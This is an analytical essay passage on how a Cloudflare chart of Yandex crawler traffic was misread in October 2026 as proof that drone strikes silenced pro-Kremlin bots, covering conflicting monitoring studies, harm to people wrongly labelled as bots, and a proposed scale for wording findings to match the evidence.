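In October 2026, a claim about Russian bots spread around the world, based on a chart that didn't measure them. Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, on 8, 9 and 11 October. A chart from Cloudflare, a company that detects and blocks automated visits to websites, showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to about 0.4% of its recent peak. Allnutt (2026) reports in *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* that people on social media concluded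 the strikes had silenced bots supporting Germany's AfD, Reform UK and Donald Trump's MAGA movement. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said that "it suddenly became a little easier to breathe" on many platforms.

The chart counted verified automated visits to websites that use Cloudflare's services, as Holnburger (2026) explains in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*. Most of the lost traffic came from Yandex's crawlers, the programs that read web pages for its search engine. Holnburger adds that even Cloudflare could hardly measure fake accounts on X or Facebook. People misread the chart because they confused these two kinds of "bot" and because of wishful thinking.

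Much of the apparent confirmation was no more independent than the two detectors that flagged everyone. *Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes* (Heer, 2026) quotes DiResta, who points out that much of it was anecdotes about how social media felt. People who had seen the chart were likely to notice quiet accounts and overlook busy ones.

Researchers who measured posts got mixed results. As mentioned earlier, Graphika found no notable decline. The monitoring company LetsData found that the Russia-linked networks it tracked had kept their weekly rhythm (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). But Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation found a drop when it examined 26 topics in Ukrainian online discussion. Messages from suspicious accounts on Facebook and Telegram fell by 83.6% on 8 October and by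 42.6% on 12 October, according to the news site Texty (*На що вплинули удари по дата-центрах російського Яндексу*, 2026). The first drop lasted only a couple of days, and there was no sharp fall after the 9 October strike, which caused only partial damage.

In November, another Ukrainian study, by CAT-UA, found that pro-Kremlin messaging fell on three of five topics on the days when strikes halted two of the data centres. Vivdych (2026), in *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*, calls these declines indirect signs of a partial dip.

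These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers followed different networks and topics. A short disruption of some accounts in Ukraine is plausible. However, the Center's data began on 6 October, which gave it only a two-day baseline before the first strike. The strikes also disrupted services that ordinary people use, so some real users may have posted less too. This evidence doesn't support the claim that support for foreign parties had come from bots in Yandex's data centres.

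### Who gets hurt

Detection errors most directly harm real people who get labelled as bots. *Gekaufte Mehrheit* (Deilmann, 2026) reports that after the strikes, one data expert noticed accounts that had gone "terribly quiet", many of which presented themselves as Trump supporters or EU sceptics. A real person with those views who didn't post for a weekend would also fit this description. Deilmann adds that nobody has shown with numbers that the strikes and the silence are connected.

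In an earlier case, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American research project, compiled a widely cited list of supposed Russian bots on Twitter. Reason (2023) reports that Yoel Roth, then Twitter's trust and safety chief, wrote in a 2018 internal email that the list included "a bunch of legitimate right-leaning accounts". Roth never said so publicly, apparently because colleagues objected. The people on the list therefore had no way to learn that Twitter, the company best placed to clear them, thought the list was wrong.

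Even a very good detector would put some real people on a published list of suspect accounts. One classifier described earlier was right about 96% of the accounts it flagged. At that rate, a list of 200 accounts would include about eight that didn't belong to the operation. Investigators can be right about the group as a whole and still wrongly accuse some of the people on the list, so they should publish individual names only after checking each one.

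False claims can also distort public decisions. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex's data centers*, reports that Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections. A chart of search-engine traffic isn't evidence that these strikes protect a vote, though there may be good military reasons for them. Heer worries that blaming foreign propaganda for hostility online also makes it easier to ignore platforms' failures and the many local people who post abuse.

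### Wording that matches the evidence

Investigators often say that activity is "consistent with" a conclusion. OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025) uses the phrase for posts that resembled a covert influence operation, and OpenAI's report on "Stop News" uses it for a mix of political and advertising work that a company running operations for hire might produce. The wording is suitably cautious, but the same evidence may fit an innocent explanation equally well. A report that uses the phrase should name the most likely innocent explanation next to it.

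A fixed scale makes it harder to exaggerate. *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), a running check on the Yandex claim by the newsletter America 2.0, used a scale of "low", "mixed", "credible" and "confirmed". "Mixed" required some independent data showing a drop in posts, "credible" required researchers to confirm a drop tied to the strikes, and "confirmed" required platforms to tie named operations to Yandex. On 12 October the newsletter rated the claim "low". The Ukrainian figures published later would arguably have raised the rating to "mixed", but not for the claims about foreign parties.

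A similar scale could work for campaigns that may be learning:

| Wording | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| "The accounts' messages changed" | A list of accounts fixed before the analysis, and a change larger than both the usual variation and the change among ordinary users |
| "The change is consistent with learning from the audience" | Messages moved toward whatever had drawn better responses, but the investigator noticed this afterwards or hasn't ruled out other causes |
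| "The accounts are probably learning from their audience" | Correct predictions recorded in advance, with the main alternatives ruled out, plus evidence from a separate source, such as platform logs of when the accounts read their results |
| "The accounts learned from their audience" | A repeated experiment in which randomly assigned responses changed the later messages, or the operator's own records showing that response figures changed them |

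"Probably" should mean that most findings with that label are right. In the example of 10,000 clusters, the label would fit clusters that passed three independent tests, since 85% of those findings would be right, but not clusters that passed only one.

The scale covers only findings about learning. Findings about deception and about who runs the accounts need separate grades, so that strong evidence of learning doesn't make a guess about the operator look stronger than it is.
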